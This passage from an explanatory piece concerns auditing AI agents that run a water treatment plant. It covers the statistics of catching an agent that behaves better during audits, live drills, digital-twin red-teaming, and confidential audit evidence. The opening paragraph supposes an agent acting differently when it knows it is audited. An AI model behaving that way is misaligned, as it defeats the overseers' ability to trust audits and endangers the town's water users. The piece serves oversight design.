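Comparing audit periods with ordinary operation might expose an agent that behaves better when audited, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose the gateway normally refuses 12 of every 10,000 dosing requests because they break a rule. Even if the agent's behaviour did not change during an audit, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing no refusals in 1,000 requests. The auditor would need roughly 2,500 requests without a refusal to reduce that chance to the usual 5% threshold, which would take at least 26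 days at no more than 96 requests a day. The comparison also works only if the agent knows about the audit while it is happening and does not think it is being audited during ordinary operation.

### Drills on a live plant

A drill can itself interrupt the water supply. If staff cut power to the dosing pump as a test and the pump does not restart, untreated water flows toward the town. Operators are right to refuse tests that could cause this kind of harm.

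Many tests are harmless, however. Blocking the dosing agent at the gateway returns the plant to its conventional controller, as happens during routine maintenance. Stopping the agent that fills the storage tank needs more care. Staff could test this when the town's demand matches the pumps' output, so the tank's level barely changes during the handover.

For dangerous scenarios, the utility can use a digital twin, a simulation of the plant that runs copies of its control software. An auditor can set the dose to 10 milligrams per litre in the simulation, let red-teaming agents attack the gateway, and repeat the exercise hundreds of times. But the twin won't reproduce any corroded relays or miswired cables in the real plant. If its model of the tank is wrong, it may also overestimate the process safety time, and the plant could then fail in an emergency after passing every simulated drill.

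Planned outages fill part of that gap, because staff can trip the real relay while the plant is shut for maintenance and confirm that the real pump loses power. But staff know the test is coming and no water is flowing, so the test reveals little about how quickly they would notice an overdose. Together, these methods can test every component and most of the handovers, but never a full overdose on a running plant. Some uncertainty therefore remains about how the parts work together, which is another reason to leave a wide margin in the timing.

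### Keeping the evidence confidential

A complete audit file would be very useful to an attacker because it would contain the network's layout, the chlorine level that triggers an automatic stop, and the tests the plant has recently failed.

The utility can let auditors inspect this material on site without taking copies, and publish only a summary. The summary should include the number of drills and failures, the slowest response and the date of the last change to the system. With those figures, a reader can apply the drill formula without learning how the gateway works. The utility can publish detailed findings once it has fixed the faults.

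SB 813 has a reasonable rule for redactions. It lets verifiers remove material from their annual reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A later investigator could then check whether a redaction protected sensitive information or only hid something embarrassing.

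Restricted disclosure still requires the public to trust the auditor. It can also keep other operators from learning about a fault they share. If one utility's drill shows that its gateway releases queued commands after a stop, every plant that uses the same gateway may have the same fault. The utility should warn the supplier and the other users directly, even if the rest of its audit file stays confidential.
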